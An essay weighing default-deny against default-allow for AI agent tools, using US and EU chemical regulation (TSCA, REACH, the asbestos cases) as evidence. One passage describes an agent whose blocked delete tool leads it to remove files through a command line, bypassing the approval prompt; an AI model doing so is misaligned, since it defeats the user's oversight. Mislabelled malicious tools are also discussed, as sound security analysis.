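# Who should bear the burden of showing an agent tool is safe before it is used

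## Agent tools, labels and the burden of proof

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. A language model on its own produces only text, so it needs an agent tool to look up a flight, send an email or delete a file. An agent tool is a function, server or skill that lets the model read data or act outside its text output. Companies write some of these tools for their own staff, but strangers write many of the others, often without providing a reliable description of what the tool can do.

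A tool that nobody has vouched for can stay blocked until someone shows that it is safe, or it can run until someone shows that it is dangerous. Governments have faced much the same choice about industrial chemicals since the 1970s. The United States and the European Union chose differently, so there is a record of how each approach has worked.

### From the request to the deleted file

Suppose a user asks an assistant to clean up old downloads on a laptop. The user types into the host application, which runs the model and forwards its tool calls to a tool server, a separate program that contains the tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting the two programs. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) illustrates the sequence with a flight booking, and the steps are the same for files. The host requests a list of tools from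 the server, and the server returns one with an entry for, say, `delete_file`. The model picks that tool and fills in a file name, the host passes the call to the server, and the server deletes the file and returns a result for the model to read.

In one of the two standard arrangements, the host starts the server on the user's machine. A tool named `delete_file` is then a stranger's code running on that machine, and nothing in the protocol limits it to deleting files.

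A skill can do the same job. It is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads and follows with the user's permissions. A clean-up skill might be a single page of instructions to find downloads older than a year and run an included script that deletes them. The agent deletes the files with the access it already has, without a `delete_file` tool appearing on any list.

A label is a machine-readable statement of what a tool does, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The Model Context Protocol project's blog, which calls labels annotations, describes four of them. They cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool interacts with external parties. An honest author would mark `delete_file` as destructive, safe to repeat (deleting a file that is already gone changes nothing) and not interacting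 with external parties. The host could then show the user which files would be deleted before running the tool. But a dishonest author could mark the same code read-only, and it would still delete the files. So "unlabeled tool" has to cover both tools with no label and tools with a label that nobody has grounds to trust.

A listing in a public registry does not show that a tool is safe. Errico and colleagues point out that a publisher only has to prove ownership of a code repository or a web domain to be listed in the MCP registry, and nobody has to read the code. When they wrote, Slack had no official MCP server, but two unofficial packages with official-sounding names could each be installed with a single command.

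### Two defaults, and the settings between them

Default-deny blocks a tool or requires specific approval for it until someone shows it is safe, while default-allow lets people use it until someone shows it is dangerous. Both rules allow tools known to be safe and block known malware, so they differ only in uncertain cases, such as an unlabeled `delete_file` tool. MCP's written rule for missing labels is cautious, though hosts differ in how far they follow it.

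Most real software falls between these extremes. A host can show an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses the call before it runs. It can also run the tool in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where `delete_file`, for example, can access only one folder. Or it can apply a conditional rule. A Model Context Protocol blog post gives the example of blocking tools that reach the outside world in any session that has already read private data. According to the same post, developers who build autonomous agents find approval prompts a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more labels than currently exist.

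An approval prompt is formally a kind of default-deny, since nothing runs until someone agrees. In practice it leaves the decision to the user, who usually knows less about the code than anyone else involved. A sandbox doesn't require anyone to understand the code, and it limits the damage whether or not the tool's author was honest. That is why the blog recommends sandboxing and network controls, rather than labels, to anyone who needs a guarantee.

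### Three burdens

People who argue about "the burden of proof" often mean different things by it. One is the burden of producing evidence, which is the duty to generate and hand over safety data. For `delete_file`, that might mean publishing the source code, or running the tool in a test folder and recording everything it touched. Another is the burden of persuasion, the rule on who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the test run looks clean but the tool downloads an update every time it starts, this rule determines whether the tool is allowed. Whether or not it is allowed, someone has to pay for the test and someone has to wait for the result.

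Licensing systems usually place the burdens of production and persuasion on the same party. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) describes them as requiring the firm both to research the risk and to convince the regulator that it has met the standard. But the two burdens can fall on different parties. Suppose an employer's security team tests every outside tool and refuses the doubtful ones. The team has to produce the evidence, but the developer of `delete_file` bears the burden of persuasion, because the tool is refused if the evidence is unclear. An employee with a full disk waits two weeks, while the developer, who could probably have documented the tool in an afternoon, contributes no evidence.

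In an open marketplace, by contrast, a tool is available from the first day. Outside researchers look for problems at their own expense and must convince the operator to remove it. People who install a harmful tool before then may lose files. A mixed rule could require the author to hand over test results but keep the tool available unless a reviewer proves it harmful. The author would then bear the burden of production and the reviewer the burden of persuasion. Calling this "shifting the burden of proof" would be misleading, because only one of the two burdens shifts.

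### When blocking beats allowing

How cautious should the default be? A short calculation gives a starting point. Let p be the probability that an unlabeled tool is harmful, H the harm if it is, and B the benefit if it is not. Blocking the tool yields zero. Allowing it yields, on average,

(1 − p)B − pH.

Blocking is better when that quantity is negative, which happens when

p > B / (B + H).

If a harmless clean-up is worth 1 and losing the user's irreplaceable files is worth −99, the threshold for blocking a tool is a 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent, chance of harm. If one unlabeled tool in 200 is harmful, allowing it is worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5 on average, and a user who blocks it forgoes that gain. If one in 50 is harmful, allowing it is worth 0.98 − 1.98 = −1 on average, so the user should block it even though it is 98 percent likely to be harmless.

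The same arithmetic applies to the middle settings. A sandbox that cuts the possible harm from 99 to 9 raises the threshold from 1 percent to 10 percent. A check that always gives the right answer, at cost c, beats allowing everything when c is below pH, and beats blocking everything when c is below (1 − p)B. If one tool in 50 is harmful, the check is worth running for any c up to 0.98, which is nearly the whole benefit of the tool. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the check is worth less than 0.01. Evidence is most valuable near the threshold, where allowing everything and blocking everything do about equally badly.

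The rule is incomplete, partly because people care about more than averages. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of a choice between a sure loss of $20 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. Most people take the sure loss, even though the gamble's average loss is slightly smaller. The rule also assumes that the person who enjoys B is the one who suffers H. This is roughly true when a tool can reach only the user's own downloads folder, but false when it can read a hospital's records. Finally, H depends on more than the tool itself. The Model Context Protocol blog gives the example of an email search tool, whose safety depends on what else the agent can do in the same session.

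These problems can be fixed. A bigger problem is that nobody knows p. An unlabeled tool leaves a data gap, meaning that people lack the basic information needed to judge whether it is dangerous, and in the example above the answer reverses as p rises from half a percent to 2 percent. People who want to allow the tool can pick the lower figure and people who want to block it can pick the higher one, and neither side can prove the other wrong. Nor is p fixed, because the choice of default changes what authors disclose, and so changes what anyone can infer about tools whose authors disclose nothing.

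### Defaults that draw out information

The idea comes from contract law. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, argued that when a contract leaves out a term, courts should sometimes supply one the parties would not want, so that at least one of them has a reason to raise the point. The usual view was that courts should supply the term most parties would have wanted. If an American sales contract omits the price, a court can fill in a reasonable one. If it omits the quantity, the court will generally not enforce it, in effect setting the quantity at zero. Since no buyer and seller want a contract for zero goods, this rule gets them to write down a quantity, which is much easier than having a court reconstruct it later. Lawyers call this kind of rule an information-forcing default.

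Default-deny can work the same way. Take 100 clean-up tools, two of them harmful, with the same values of B and H as before. Under default-allow, authors gain nothing by proving their tools safe, so users get the pool as it is, and using all 100 tools yields 98 − 198 = −100. Blocking all 100 yields zero. Suppose instead that the host blocks unproven tools but admits any that pass an outside test, and that 90 of the 98 harmless tools' authors take the test. Users get 90 working tools, minus the resources spent on testing. Of the ten tools still blocked, two are harmful. That is 20 percent, far above the threshold, so an author's decision not to have a tool tested is now a good reason to refuse it.

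The example works only because it assumes two things about the proof. First, a dishonest author cannot supply it as easily as an honest one. A label that the author types in fails this condition completely. Second, supplying the proof is worth the honest author's while. Many tool authors give their work away, and if the test takes more time or money than they are willing to spend, they will leave and many good tools will be blocked.

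Sachs makes the corresponding argument for chemicals. A manufacturer that must prove safety before selling has a profit motive to study its own products. If the government must prove danger instead, the manufacturer has reason not to study them, because a bad test result can only hurt it. Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar whom Sachs cites, called the result "strategic ignorance". Lawsuits by injured people may not solve this problem, and Sachs thinks they make it worse, because a company's own research into a hazard could later expose it to liability.

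### Fail-safe defaults

Computer security has a similar rule, but the argument for it concerns mistakes rather than incentives. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for controlling access to stored information. One of them, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is the fail-safe default: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access unless a listed condition allows it.

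They argue that every access system contains errors, and that people find some kinds sooner than others. If `delete_file` is wrongly left off a list of permitted tools, the user notices the same day and complains. But if it is wrongly left off a list of forbidden tools, it can run, and nobody may notice until they look for a file it deleted. In a large system someone will always overlook something, so it is safer to block any tool that hasn't been explicitly permitted.

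This is a strong argument, but it depends on refusal being harmless. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, traces that assumption to the systems Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, whose purpose was to let people use information. In those systems, a person who is denied a new permission is no worse off than before. Software now controls cars, heating and aircraft, where a refusal can leave someone unable to stop what is already happening. Massacci's grimmest example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. By his account, the pilots tried and failed to override anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor readings. Refusal is harmless for some agent tools and harmful for others. Blocking `delete_file` only leaves unwanted files on the disk, but blocking a tool that revokes a stolen password leaves the thief logged in.

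Saltzer and Schroeder described their eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of the eight is ease of use, because people must apply the protection routinely and correctly. A host that interrupts its user forty times a day satisfies one principle but undermines ease of use. A review that looks too long can also deter an author from writing a tool at all. This kind of wrongful refusal goes unnoticed, because users complain only about blocked tools they wanted.

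### Sunstein's objection and Sachs's reply

Sunstein's attack on the precautionary principle centers on those unseen losses. Risk lawyers sum up this family of ideas as "better safe than sorry". Sunstein accepts the weak version, that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason to refuse to regulate, as a truism. He objects to a strong version, under which any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment creates something like a presumption in favor of stringent controls, even if the evidence is speculative and the controls are expensive.

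Sunstein objects that such a rule gives no direction at all, because precaution creates risks of its own. This is a better objection than the more obvious one, that the rule costs too much. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them, a problem known as drug lag. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water could raise the price of local water enough that some people switch to private wells with more arsenic. A regulator who applied the strong principle to every side of these cases could neither act nor refrain from acting. Sunstein argues that people find the principle usable because they consider only some of the risks. In particular, they feel losses from the status quo much more keenly than benefits that never arrive.

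Blocking an agent tool can create a substitute risk. If a host blocks `delete_file` but the agent also has a command line, the agent can delete the files that way, without an approval prompt designed for deletion. Errico and colleagues list retrying a blocked operation by another path among the ways a well-meaning agent does damage.

Sachs answers by defending a narrower principle than the one Sunstein attacks. Under his version, regulation should presumptively apply to activities that pose *serious* threats, even under scientific uncertainty, and the proponent of the activity carries the burden of overcoming that presumption. Sachs rejects zero-risk versions, and he would let the response range from a ban down to a use restriction or a warning. He also denies that the principle excludes weighing costs against benefits. A statute could require the proponent to show that the benefits are larger,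 which would shift the analysis from the government to the proponent. He points out that Americans already live under strong precaution in several areas, the best known being the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs.

Sachs's basic reply to the paralysis objection is that some default has to apply when the evidence runs out. A rule designed to avoid false alarms will sometimes delay action too long, and one designed to avoid missed dangers will sometimes trigger it too early. Declining to choose leaves the existing default in place. He concedes that strong precaution does not suit every risk. Lawsuits and contracts may be enough where a hazard is identifiable and affects a few people who can sue or bargain over it. Strong precaution suits harms that are widespread, slow to appear or hard to trace to a cause. It would therefore suit a tool that quietly copies thousands of people's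 correspondence, but would be a poor fit for one that deletes its own user's downloads.

Sachs seems to have the better of the argument about paralysis. Sunstein's objection defeats a universal rule with a very low trigger, but not a law that names a class of serious risks and specifies who must produce the data. A weaker form of the objection still holds. Drug approval is Sachs's best example of strong precaution working, and it is also Sunstein's most familiar example of its drawbacks. Both men can be right about it. Neither the example nor the definitions can settle whether the information that a cautious default brings out is worth the products it delays or prevents.

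### Two chemical laws and four measures

Chemical regulators have worked under both defaults long enough to provide evidence about them. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which the US Congress passed in 1976, companies could keep selling chemicals already on the market, and the Environmental Protection Agency could restrict one only after finding an "unreasonable risk". Liebler, in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, describes this as a presumption of innocence. Since Congress amended the act in 2016, companies have had to wait for the agency's finding before selling a new chemical.

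The European Union's 2006 REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) requires a company to register a chemical with a file of safety data in order to sell it, a rule known by the slogan "no data, no market." For the substances that worry regulators most, REACH also sets a date after which a company may sell them only with specific authorization, which the company must justify.

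Four measures allow these laws to be compared with each other and with the rules for agent tools. The most direct is data, meaning how much basic safety information was produced and who produced it. The second is the money and time spent on compliance, including whether the people best able to pay did so. The third is innovation, which is harder to measure because it means estimating how many new chemicals or tools would have appeared under another rule. The fourth is harm, which the rules are meant to prevent. For chemicals, harm is the hardest of the four to measure, since an illness may follow an exposure by decades and have several other possible causes. When an agent tool deletes a file, the harm is easier to trace, provided someone notices the file is missing.

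## TSCA from 1976 to 2016: chemicals allowed until shown dangerous

When Congress passed TSCA in 1976, it declared that data on the effects of chemicals "should be the responsibility of those who manufacture and those who process" them (quoted in Denison, 2007). Denison's *High Hopes, Low Marks* reports that in thirty years the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had compelled safety tests on about 200 of the tens of thousands of chemicals in American commerce. Denison worked for Environmental Defense, an advocacy group, but government auditors arrived at much the same count.

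Those auditors work for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reviews the act section by section. The count was low mostly because of who had to show what before regulators could act.

### Who had to show what

TSCA covers industrial chemicals such as solvents and the ingredients of plastics. It excludes pesticides, food, drugs and cosmetics, mostly because other laws cover them. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and all of them stayed there. The act allowed EPA to review them but did not require it to, and it set no deadline or method for doing so.

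A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making it. The notice described the chemical, the production process, the expected volume and uses, and the likely exposure of workers and others. The company also had to submit any test results it already had, but it did not have to run any tests. If EPA did nothing within the 90 days, production could begin.

EPA had three main powers to interrupt this, and each required it to establish something first.

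| Power | What EPA had to find | Use by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Order companies to test a chemical | It may present an unreasonable risk, or production and exposure are substantial; existing data are insufficient and testing is necessary | Fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals |
| Restrict a new chemical until data arrive | Information is insufficient, and the chemical may present an unreasonable risk or will have substantial production and exposure | Orders on more than 1,200 chemicals |
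| Restrict a chemical already on the market | It presents or will present an unreasonable risk, and the rule is the least burdensome one that protects people adequately | Five chemicals or groups of chemicals |

Congress did not define "unreasonable risk". To use the third power, EPA had to weigh a chemical's harm against its benefits, the available substitutes and the effect on the economy. A court could throw out the resulting rule if "substantial evidence" did not support it.

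### Needing data to ask for data

The first power, to order toxicity tests, should have filled the data gap. But before ordering a test, EPA had to find that the chemical might be dangerous, and the best evidence of that would usually have been a toxicity test. Denison calls this "a classic Catch 22".

The act also let EPA order tests based on a chemical's production and exposure, without any evidence of toxicity. In practice, EPA needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with the chemical, whether they breathed it or absorbed it through the skin, how much, and for how long. It could not measure this for thousands of chemicals, so it relied on estimates. EPA also had to find that existing data were insufficient. If companies would not volunteer what they had, EPA could issue one rule to collect it, which took months or years, and then a second rule to order the missing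 tests.

EPA officials told GAO that a test rule took two to ten years to finish. In 1994, they had estimated that each rule cost the agency about $68,500 to $234,000. From 1979 to 2005, the agency required tests on fewer than 200 existing chemicals. At that pace, requiring tests on all 62,000 would have taken more than 8,000 years.

The earlier calculation showed that evidence is most valuable when nobody can tell whether the chance of harm is above or below the threshold. TSCA made evidence hardest to get in those cases, because the EPA could more easily order tests on a chemical that people already had specific reasons to suspect than on one they knew nothing about.

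EPA had some ways out of this circle. "May present" is a lower bar than "presents", and the agency could sometimes argue from the known effects of a similar chemical. From 1979 it also negotiated voluntary testing agreements with companies, until a federal court held in 1984 that it could not use them in place of the rule-making Congress had prescribed. In 1986 EPA replaced them with agreements it considered enforceable, which covered about 60 chemicals by 2005. Testing under these agreements usually began within a year. EPA formally decided not to require tests for another 250 chemicals, in a number of cases because companies or others had supplied the data after the process began. The count of fewer than 200 therefore understates what the power achieved, since the threat of a rule was sometimes enough to get the data. Even with all of these added, the total is under one percent of the existing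 chemicals.

### Judging new chemicals by their relatives

Companies had little reason to test new chemicals voluntarily. A test could take more than a year, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. EPA estimated that most notices contained no test data and that only about 15 percent contained health or safety tests.

EPA scientists predicted a new chemical's toxicity by comparing its molecule with similar molecules that had already been tested, a method known as structure-activity analysis. If the most similar ones were harmless and the expected exposure was low, EPA usually dropped the chemical from further review. About 20 percent of notices went on to a full review.

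EPA defended this as reasonable screening. Its models made deliberately cautious predictions, so they were more likely to flag a harmless chemical for some extra review than to miss a dangerous one that could then reach the market. The agency also considered volumes and uses, not just the models' predictions. Its reviews led to some action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies submitted, or about one in nine.

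That is a reasonable defense of using the models to decide where to look first, but the evidence for it was thin. EPA's belief that the models erred on the safe side rested on limited validation studies, and officials acknowledged that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory purposes. In 1993 EPA and the European Union compared the predictions with real test results that companies had submitted in Europe. The methods did well at identifying chemicals that break down slowly and less well at identifying those that break down readily, partly because EPA's model measured a different kind of breakdown. A 2001 study by PPG Industries, a chemical company, found that predictions about polymers were highly accurate for rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for the growth of algae. Predictions of general effects on human health depended on finding a suitably similar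 chemical, which might not exist for a truly novel molecule.

The exposure estimate could also go out of date. Once production began, a company could make far more of the chemical than its notice had predicted, or sell it for other uses, without telling EPA. To prevent this, the agency could write a rule requiring new notice of a significant new use, and it did so for about 570 chemicals.

The one-in-nine figure includes more than 1,600 chemicals for which the "action" was the company withdrawing its notice, sometimes after learning that EPA planned to impose controls or ask for tests. Officials said that a company unsure of its market would often give up rather than pay for testing. Some of these chemicals may have been dangerous, but others may have been harmless and not worth the cost of proving it. Sunstein accuses defenders of precaution of overlooking such losses, which may have occurred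 even under a law that generally allowed chemicals until they were shown to be dangerous.

Companies could also keep much of what they told EPA secret. About 95 percent of notices contained some information that the company claimed as confidential. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in hiding formulas from competitors, but a claim stood unless EPA challenged it, and EPA challenged only about 14 a year. Companies withdrew nearly all of the challenged claims, which suggests that many of the others would also have failed if challenged, although EPA did pick the ones it thought weakest. EPA generally could not show confidential material to state regulators or foreign governments. Officials said this hampered an international effort to check the models they relied on.

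### Measuring the data gap

The best-known early measurement came from the National Research Council in 1984. Its committees combined lists of drugs, pesticides, food additives, cosmetic ingredients and TSCA chemicals, about 53,500 substances, and drew a random sample of 675. From those with at least minimal toxicity information, they picked 100 at random for close study. The study's *Summary and Conclusions* estimated that a complete health hazard assessment was possible for about 18 percent of drugs and drug ingredients, 10 percent of pesticides, 5 percent of food additives and 2 percent of cosmetic ingredients. The committees found no TSCA chemicals with enough data for a complete assessment.

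The National Academies' *Data Evaluation* describes the methods. The screen for minimal information checked for five types of test: short-term, medium-term and long-term toxicity, effects on reproduction and development, and mutations. For the 100 substances that got the full review, experts compared every study with a standard protocol, but accepted older work that departed from it if the science was sound. Only 40 of the 100 were TSCA chemicals, so the margins of error are wide. Even so, zero is a striking result, because all 40 had already passed the screen for minimal information. *Toxic Ignorance* (Roe, Pease and colleagues, 1997) reports the study's finding that 78 percent of chemicals made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year lacked even that minimum.

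Drugs and pesticides, the categories with the longest history of compulsory testing, ranked best. This would be expected if the burden of producing evidence determines how much evidence there is. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compulsory testing, though, because people take drugs deliberately and manufacturers would have had reasons to test them anyway.

In 1998, EPA made its own count of the data available on all 2,863 chemicals that companies had produced or imported in amounts above a million pounds in 1990. It looked for data on six basic subjects: short-term toxicity, toxicity from repeated doses, effects on reproduction and development, mutations, harm to wildlife, and what happens to the chemical in the environment. Data on all six are enough for a first screening but well short of a full risk assessment. EPA found no data on any of the six for 43 percent of the chemicals,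 and data on all six for only 7 percent.

All these studies relied wholly or mainly on public data. The 1984 committees knew that manufacturers had more in their files and asked them for it, with mixed success. They reasoned that if outsiders couldn't review the data, then "in an operational sense, they do not exist." That is reasonable for a regulator or a neighbor of a chemical plant, but it leaves open whether companies hadn't tested their chemicals or had tested them without publishing the results, which would call for a different remedy. EPA's next program partly answered that question.

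### The High Production Volume Challenge

In October 1998 EPA invited manufacturers to supply the missing data voluntarily, through a program it launched with Environmental Defense and two industry associations. A company could "sponsor" any of about 2,800 high-volume chemicals, collect the existing data, propose a way to supply whatever was missing, and let the public comment on the plan. EPA might issue a test rule for chemicals without a sponsor. Final data were due by the end of 2004.

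Companies had sponsored 2,222 chemicals by July 2004, according to EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*. Sponsors submitted roughly 11,600 existing studies, 59 percent of which had never been public. So the 43 percent of chemicals with "no data" in the 1998 count must have included some that companies had tested without publishing the results.

Companies' thousands of unpublished studies complicate the previous section's argument about strategic ignorance, which holds that a company has every reason not to study its own products. At least for large-volume chemicals, companies did a good deal of testing and had little reason to share it. TSCA required them to report evidence of a substantial risk immediately, but generally did not require them to submit tests that found nothing wrong. EPA officials wanted those reassuring results too, because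 they would have improved the models.

Still, existing studies filled only part of the gap. *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals* (Bishop, Manuppello et al., 2012) examined the plans for 1,420 chemicals and counted how sponsors met each requirement that would normally call for an animal test. Sponsors met 27 percent of these requirements with existing results for the chemical itself and 6.6 percent with new animal tests. For 55 percent, they used "read-across", which means grouping similar chemicals and applying the results for one to another. In most of the remaining cases, a test made no sense. Butyllithium, for example, reacts so violently with air, moisture and animal tissue that a toxicity test would have killed the animals cruelly without producing any useful information.

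Bishop and colleagues, who worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, regard this outcome largely as a success. They estimate that testing everything separately could have used 3.5 million animals, whereas the program used about 127,000. They also argue that the gap studies of 1997 and 1998 exaggerated the problem because they overlooked many databases. The unpublished studies show that they are partly right. But read-across is the same kind of inference from similar molecules that EPA was already making for new chemicals, and its reliability depends on how well the chemicals are grouped. EPA's *Status Report on the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge Program* (2001) shows that a single group could be very large. Of the 325 chemicals in the first 46 plans, 161 belonged to one plan for petroleum gases, and nearly all of those came with no data of their own. Denison reports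 that EPA or Environmental Defense raised substantial concerns about a large majority of the initial submissions, although sponsors seem to have dealt with many of them in revisions.

The program also ran late. In July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, 40 percent of the original chemicals had final data sets. Another 20 percent had only an initial submission, 15 percent had neither, and 10 percent had no sponsor. EPA had exempted or removed the rest. The threat behind the program proved weak, since EPA had issued test rules for only 16 of the 265 chemicals without sponsors. Issuing more would have required the slow procedure that the program was meant to avoid. Meanwhile, nearly 600 other chemicals had reached high volumes, and companies had sponsored only 40 percent of them.

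Denison gave the industry a D and EPA a C-minus. Those grades seem a little harsh, since by his own account the program was producing basic data on more chemicals, in much less time, than anything before it. GAO had pointed out a more serious limit in 2005, one that lay outside the program. Even with the new data, EPA would have to prove an unreasonable risk before it could restrict a chemical, and its officials had found that standard difficult to meet.

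### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of minerals that separate into very fine fibers. Builders used it for decades as fireproofing and insulation. Inhaling the fibers can cause lung cancer and other diseases, and these dangers were well documented by the 1970s.

EPA began work on an asbestos rule in 1979. It reviewed more than 100 studies of the health risks and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned the manufacture, import, processing and distribution of asbestos in almost all products. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

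The court accepted that EPA had made an initial showing that the products were dangerous, but objected to how EPA had justified banning them. Because TSCA required the least burdensome rule that would protect people adequately, the court held that EPA should have started with the mildest option, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved to a stricter one only if the mildest was not enough. EPA had not calculated the risk that would remain under intermediate rules because it believed that no exposure was entirely safe. The court also criticized EPA for banning products that had no substitute yet, saying that the agency "bears a tough burden" in such cases.

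The court's position has some merit. If a workplace exposure limit would prevent 90 percent of the deaths from a product at a tenth of the cost of a ban, a regulator should know that before choosing the ban. A regulator who ends the analysis at "no level is safe" will not find out. TSCA did not demand zero risk, and Congress itself had written the words "least burdensome" into the law.

This takes a lot of work. The agency has to estimate how many deaths would remain and how much money would be spent under a warning label, an exposure limit, a partial ban and a full ban, and the estimates differ between brake linings, pipes and roofing. EPA officials told GAO that the costs of a rule are usually easier to document than the risks of the chemical or the benefits of controlling it. A company can price a new production line, for example, but nobody can say exactly how many cancers a given limit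 will prevent thirty years later. If the agency loses whenever its evidence on some intermediate option is incomplete, a well-studied carcinogen can stay on sale because of gaps in the analysis of the remedies.

For most existing chemicals, EPA could not get past the burden of producing evidence. With asbestos, it had the evidence after ten years of work but failed to meet the burden of persuasion. More testing by the manufacturers would not have changed the outcome.

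The ruling appears to have discouraged EPA from restricting chemicals. GAO director Stephenson told a House subcommittee in *Chemical Regulation* (2009) that EPA had not completed a ban or limit on any existing chemical under this power since 1991. By then, the European Union and several other countries had essentially banned asbestos.

American companies abandoned most uses of asbestos without a general ban, in large part because sick workers sued. But some uses stayed legal for another three decades. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement when it amended the act in 2016, and in March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the form of asbestos that American industry still used. Industry associations challenged the rule in court on behalf of chemical producers, including chlorine makers. A steelworkers' union and a coalition of health experts and firefighters also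 sued, because they thought the rule was too weak.

The case went to the same court that had struck down the first ban. On November 19, 2026, the court dismissed every challenge. Writing for a three-judge panel in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) explained that no petitioner had standing, because none had properly shown that the rule injured it in a way the court could remedy. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the rule the first asbestos ban under TSCA to outlast an appeal. The judges did not consider whether EPA's evidence was good enough, so the decision does not show how a similar ban would fare against a challenger with standing. Gelman, a lawyer who represents injured workers, adds that the asbestos already in place from earlier decades remains unregulated. It took 45 years to get from the start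 of EPA's work to a ban that held.

### Who saved and who paid

Companies saved the cost of tests they didn't have to run. For a new chemical, they could save hundreds of thousands of dollars and avoid a year's delay. For an existing one, they saved the whole cost of compliance, since they could carry on as before unless EPA asked for data. GAO gives no good estimate of the total. The 1,600 withdrawn notices suggest that the sums mattered, because a request for data was enough to end some projects.

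The agency paid for the legal findings, the exposure estimates, the models and the court cases. The upper figure for a single test rule, $234,000, is comparable to the price of an expensive toxicity test. The government could therefore spend as much on ordering a test as a company would spend on running it, before anyone learned anything new about the chemical's toxicity. Simply requiring the test would have been better for everyone except a company that wanted to avoid running it.

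The law was only partly responsible for EPA's lack of safety data. In 2005 American companies expected that they would soon have to send safety data on many of their chemicals to regulators in Canada and Europe. Industry representatives told GAO that they had no objection to giving EPA the same data and that doing so would add little to their costs. EPA already had the authority to require copies but had no plan or timetable for getting them.

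## TSCA since 2016: new chemicals wait for a finding

In June 2016 Congress amended TSCA through the Lautenberg Act, which made default-deny the rule for new chemicals. Until then, a company could start making a new chemical if EPA did nothing for 90 days. Now it has to wait for EPA to make a finding about the chemical, even if that takes much longer. A chemical already on the market can still stay there until EPA shows that it is dangerous.

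### What the amendments changed

EPA must now answer each company's notice with one of three findings, as the Fifth Circuit explained in a 2024 opinion. If EPA finds that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, the agency must restrict or ban it. If EPA has too little information, or finds that the chemical may present such a risk, it must issue an order limiting production or use, often until the company supplies test results. The company can go ahead without restrictions only if EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk.

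| Situation | 1976 act | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA has made no finding on a new chemical after 90 days | Company may start production | Company keeps waiting |
| EPA has too little information on a new chemical | EPA could restrict it | EPA must restrict it as far as necessary |
| EPA wants tests | It usually had to write a rule | It can issue an order |
| Chemical is already on the market | EPA had no duty to review it | EPA reviews chemicals in order of priority |
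| EPA wants to restrict an existing chemical | It had to weigh risk against cost and choose the least burdensome adequate rule | It judges the risk without regard to cost and restricts the chemical as far as necessary to remove that risk |

The amendments put the burden of persuasion for new chemicals on companies, since missing information now leads to a restriction. They shifted much less of the burden of producing evidence. Congress still did not require companies to submit a standard set of safety tests with each notice, so EPA's scientists often have to predict a chemical's toxicity from similar molecules.

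For existing chemicals, Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement that had helped defeat the 1989 asbestos ban. It also required EPA to keep at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation at a time and to finish each evaluation within three and a half years. EPA lists about 42,000 chemicals as active in American commerce. At 20 every three and a half years, evaluating them all would take more than 7,000 years, not much less than the 8,000 years implied by the old pace of test rules. Nobody proposes to evaluate them all, and many are probably harmless, but EPA has to pick the ones that most need evaluation.

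EPA has also struggled to keep to the schedule. It named 1,2-dichloroethane, which manufacturers use mainly to make an ingredient of PVC plastic, a high priority in December 2019. It published the final evaluation on May 5, 2026, nearly three years after the latest date the law allowed. EPA found an unreasonable risk to health in 15 uses, all because of exposure at work, according to *The Chemical Compound* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter. Publishing the evaluation started the time limit for writing a rule but didn't restrict any of those uses.

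Because new and existing chemicals face such different rules, a lot depends on what counts as new. The Fifth Circuit's 2024 opinion concerned Inhance Technologies, which had treated plastic containers with fluorine gas since 1983. EPA learned that the process created PFOA, a toxic chemical that stays in the environment for a very long time. It used its power over significant new uses to order the company to stop. The court threw out the orders because a practice about forty years old was not a new use. EPA could still act against the process through its power over existing chemicals, but it would have to follow the slower procedure and prove the risk itself.

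### East Fork Enterprises v. EPA

Methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers and adhesives, was the first existing chemical that EPA finished evaluating under the amended law. It can cause cancer and brain damage, and high exposures can kill quickly. When EPA announced restrictions in April 2024, it reported that at least 88 people had died from acute exposure since 1980, most of them workers refinishing bathtubs or stripping paint.

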